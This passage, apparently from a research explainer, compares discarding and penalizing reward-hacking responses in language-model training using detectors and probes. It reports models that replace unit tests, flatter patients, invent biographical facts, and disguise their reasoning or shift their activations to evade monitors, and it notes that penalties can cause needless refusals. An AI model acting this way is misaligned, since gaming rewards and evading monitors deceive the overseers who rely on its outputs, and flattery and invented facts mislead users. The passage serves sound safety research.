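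In a follow-up with ten runs of 400 steps, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that discarding hacks identified by perfect labels failed in four runs. The code removed every hack from both the policy gradient and the group average but still applied the KL penalty to the discarded responses, so a missing KL penalty can't explain the failures.

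This is because the filter kept some responses that replaced the tests. A response counted as a hack only if it replaced the tests, passed its own version and failed the real ones. If it replaced the tests and also solved the problem, it counted as correct, and training reinforced everything in it, including the replacement tests. Wong and colleagues found that these responses, along with failed attempts at hacking, came to make up most of what the filter kept.

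The filter also makes replacing the tests look more useful than it is. Suppose the policy solves 20% of problems whether or not it replaces the tests. Of 100 responses that replace them, say 20 are correct, 70 are hacks and 10 fail even their own tests. Discarding the hacks leaves 30 responses, of which 67% are correct. If another 100 responses leave the tests alone, the filter keeps them all, and 20% are correct. Replacing the tests appears to more than triple the success rate, so GRPO reinforces it.

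A penalty equal to the reward for correctness avoids this. The 70 hacks stay in the group with the same reward as failures, and both kinds of response have a success rate of 20%. The numbers are invented, but the effect follows from the definition of a hack. Masking responses that reach the length limit creates a similar incentive to turn wrong answers into responses that the filter removes.

A broader filter would discard every response that replaces the tests, whether or not the response is correct. Wong and colleagues pair discarding with an oversensitive detector so that the filter removes many of the attempted hacks too.

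### What detector errors do

A real detector misses some hacks and flags some honest responses. Discarding the flagged responses removes the detected hacks from the update, but any missed hacks still earn the full reward, so training still reinforces hacking on average. Catching 90% of hacks greatly slows their growth but can't reverse it.

The missed hacks also make up a growing share of the remaining data as hacking spreads. Suppose the detector catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 10% of honest responses. If half the batch is hacks, they make up 10% of what remains after filtering, but if 90% of the batch is hacks, they make up half of what remains. In one run in *Steering RL Training*, the filter was discarding more than half of all responses, and hacks came to dominate each update.

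A penalty can reverse the push if it is large enough. Let $r$ be the share of hacks the detector catches, $f$ the share of honest responses it wrongly flags, $c$ the penalty, and $q$ the chance that an honest attempt succeeds. In the coding task, a hack earns $3.5-rc$ on average and an honest attempt earns $0.5+3q-fc$, so honesty pays better when

$$(r-f)\,c>3(1-q)$$

This generalizes a comparison that Wong and colleagues make for a detector with 90% accuracy. With $r=0.9$, $f=0.1$ and $c=3$, a hack earns 0.8, and an honest attempt earns more only if it succeeds over 20% of the time. The model's success rate on the training problems started at about 20%. One of the three penalty runs with this detector ended in heavy hacking.

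Raising the penalty to 4 would cut the hack's average reward to −0.1, below the 0.5 that most wrong answers receive. By the inequality, honest responses would then have a higher average reward than the hack on every problem. But each false alarm would also reduce an honest response's reward by more.

The inequality helps explain why one of the real detectors in the follow-up did badly. This detector was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and it had been trained to recognize deception on other tasks. On a test set of coding responses, it caught 51% of hacks and wrongly flagged about 10% of the other responses. At those rates, with a penalty of 3, honest responses would earn more reward on average than hacks only on problems that the policy solved at least 59% of the time. Most of the runs with this penalty ended in hacking.

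This is only a rough guide, because a policy has to discover a hack before the hack can raise its reward. With 70% accuracy and a penalty of 3, honest attempts should earn more reward than hacking only if they succeed more than 60% of the time, yet none of the three penalty runs with such a detector in *Steering RL Training* exceeded 20% hacking. Those detectors made errors at random. If a detector consistently misses certain kinds of hack, training can favor them, and the detector's accuracy may fall below what was measured before training.

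That study tested five detectors, each in three runs that discarded flagged responses and three that penalized them. Hacking exceeded 20% in four of the 15 runs that discarded responses and one of the 15 that penalized them. The difference is in the expected direction but small enough to be due to chance.

The one advantage of discarding over penalizing was that the model scored about 2.3 percentage points higher on problem solving at the same detector accuracy. Discarding an honest response by mistake only reduces the amount of data, whereas penalizing it teaches the policy to avoid whatever that response did well.

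### The cost of penalties

A penalty can also be too large. In the three-response example, any penalty above 1.5 gives the failed response a positive advantage, because the penalized hack lowers the group average below zero. Wong and colleagues saw a similar effect when they made the penalty proportional to the detector's score, up to twice the reward for correctness. In 40% of those runs, the policy stopped attempting the problems. In runs that collapsed this way, the policy typically wrote short programs that did nothing useful, such as printing "Hello, world!", and the detector didn't flag them. Only 12 of 670 runs overall collapsed like this. Penalties of half the normal size, however, didn't reduce hacking at all.

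The effect of a penalty also depends on what it is applied to. Wong and colleagues cite *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), in which a language model read the policy's written reasoning and training penalized signs of reward hacking. The policy learned to write reasoning that disguised its intentions, and it still hacked at high rates.

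Discarding responses would have the same problem if the detector read the same reasoning. If the filter removes every response in which the model admits to a hack, only hidden hacks still earn a reward. The model would still shift towards hidden hacks, though probably more slowly, because discarding doesn't directly discourage admissions. With either treatment, it is safer to flag responses for what the model did, such as replacing the tests, than for what it admitted. The LeetCode experiments could not reveal this problem, because the model wrote no separate reasoning before its answers.

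How a penalty enters training can also matter. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) compared subtracting a penalty from the reward with adding it to the loss. Subtracting it from the reward kept hacking near zero in all three runs with each of two detectors. Of the four penalties added to the loss, three eventually failed in every run, and the fourth failed in one of three runs.

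A likely reason is that a reward penalty only changes how strongly training favors each sampled response, whereas a penalty in the loss sends gradients through the detector. Training can then lower the detector's score by changing the model's internal activations without changing its behavior. By step 720, the detectors used in the loss no longer flagged known hacks at their original thresholds, even in runs where the policy rarely hacked.

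### Removing hacks from supervised training data

Hacking can also persist after filtering in supervised training. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each included one incorrect test. They used a system prompt to urge the model to pass the tests even if that meant writing special cases for them, and 28% of its responses contained such special cases. The team kept only honest solutions, checked by a language model and by hand, leaving 146 examples.

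They then trained the model on these examples with supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. Hacking fell when the training data included the original system prompt but rose when they deleted the prompt, even though no example contained a hack.

The probable cause is the reasoning that preceded the answers. In half of the examples, the reasoning included a mention of the tests, and in 32% it included a stated intention to pass them. Because the prompt that would have explained this reasoning was absent, the model learned to reason about the tests without being asked. Training on the answers alone would check this explanation, but Azarbal and colleagues had not done so.

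The effect also depended on the model. Training on the same data without the prompt raised hacking in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked often to begin with. But in every model, deleting the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it.

PPO normally trains on each response together with the prompt that produced it, which matches the condition where hacking fell, so the study is not evidence that filtering a PPO buffer will backfire. It is relevant because labels for the final answer can miss a habit that leads to hacks, just as the LeetCode labels missed replacement tests in correct programs.

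Removing hacks before reinforcement learning worked much better in *Countdown-Code*, by Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026). They fine-tuned small models on 15,599 solutions that OpenAI's o4-mini wrote for arithmetic puzzles. Fewer than 200 of these (about 1.2%) had passed by tampering with the puzzle or its tests. After further training with GRPO, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model hacked in 96% of its responses. The same model did not learn to hack when it was trained without the fine-tuning step.

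When Khalifa and colleagues removed the tampered solutions before fine-tuning, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. The model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than with any other method they tried. Penalizing hacks during reinforcement learning cut hacking below 20% and let honest performance recover. The largest penalty was 0.75, which left a hack with a reward of 0.25. A failure received 0, so hacking still increased the reward on puzzles that the model couldn't solve.

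Discarding worked here because the hacks came from another model, so deleting them from the data removed the main source of the hacking. In a rollout buffer, the policy wrote the hacks itself and can write them again after the filter removes them. Clean starting data would not prevent hacking in every model either, since two of the eight that Khalifa and colleagues tested learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone.

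### Flattery, invented facts and unsafe answers

Most of these tests involve tampering with code. Wong and colleagues also tried discarding and penalizing responses in two tasks closer to honesty, again with ten runs each.

In one experiment, patients asked medical questions and suggested a diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. A response earned 1 for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. The model learned to flatter patients. Penalizing responses flagged by a probe made no difference. The researchers then lowered the probe's threshold, replaced some hard questions with easier ones, and discarded flagged responses instead of penalizing them. Together, these changes cut the rate of false agreement by 22.4 points compared with no intervention, to the level of a model trained without the faulty reward. Medical accuracy fell by 1.2 points.

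This is the best result for discarding in either study. However, on a test set, the probe at this threshold flagged 48% of the non-flattering responses as well as 75% of the flattering ones. A penalty from a language-model judge did equally well after similar changes, cutting false agreement by 23.2 points without reducing accuracy.

In the other task, the model wrote short biographies. The reward gave double weight to the number of facts, and the model responded by inventing facts. The table shows average scores for new biographies, on a scale from 0 to 1. "Correctness" is the share of claims that a Wikipedia extract supported.

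| Training | Detail | Correctness | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Equal weights | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Double weight for detail | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Same, discarding with a probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| Same, penalty from a judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

The penalty reduced the share of biographies full of invented facts by 86.2 points, while discarding reduced it by only 9. Much of that gap comes from the detectors, because the probe used for discarding caught only about 30% of the invented biographies that appeared during training. When Wong and colleagues used the same probe to penalize responses instead, the results were slightly better, so discarding had no advantage here.

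The biographies also show that a less honest model can score higher. With the equal weights the designers intended, the model that invented facts had a total reward of 1.46, compared with 1.25 for the one trained with the judge's penalty.

There is less evidence on harmful answers. Zhou and colleagues' dialogue tests and Gong and colleagues' work on InfOES both measured harmlessness, but neither these studies nor the toxicity experiments with IIF and RINSE compared discarding a harmful answer with penalizing it. Wong and colleagues leave training for broader alignment goals to future work.

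A useful comparison needs to count needless refusals as well as harmful answers. Suppose a reward model gives the same rewards as in the three-response example: 1 to a fluent answer that helps with a dangerous request, 0.5 to a safe answer that helps with the legitimate part, and 0 to a flat refusal. Discarding the harmful answer and recomputing the baseline favors the safe answer over the refusal but leaves the harmful answer as likely as before. A penalty of 2 makes the harmful answer much less likely but also makes the refusal more likely. Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, the penalty could make it refuse harmless requests too.
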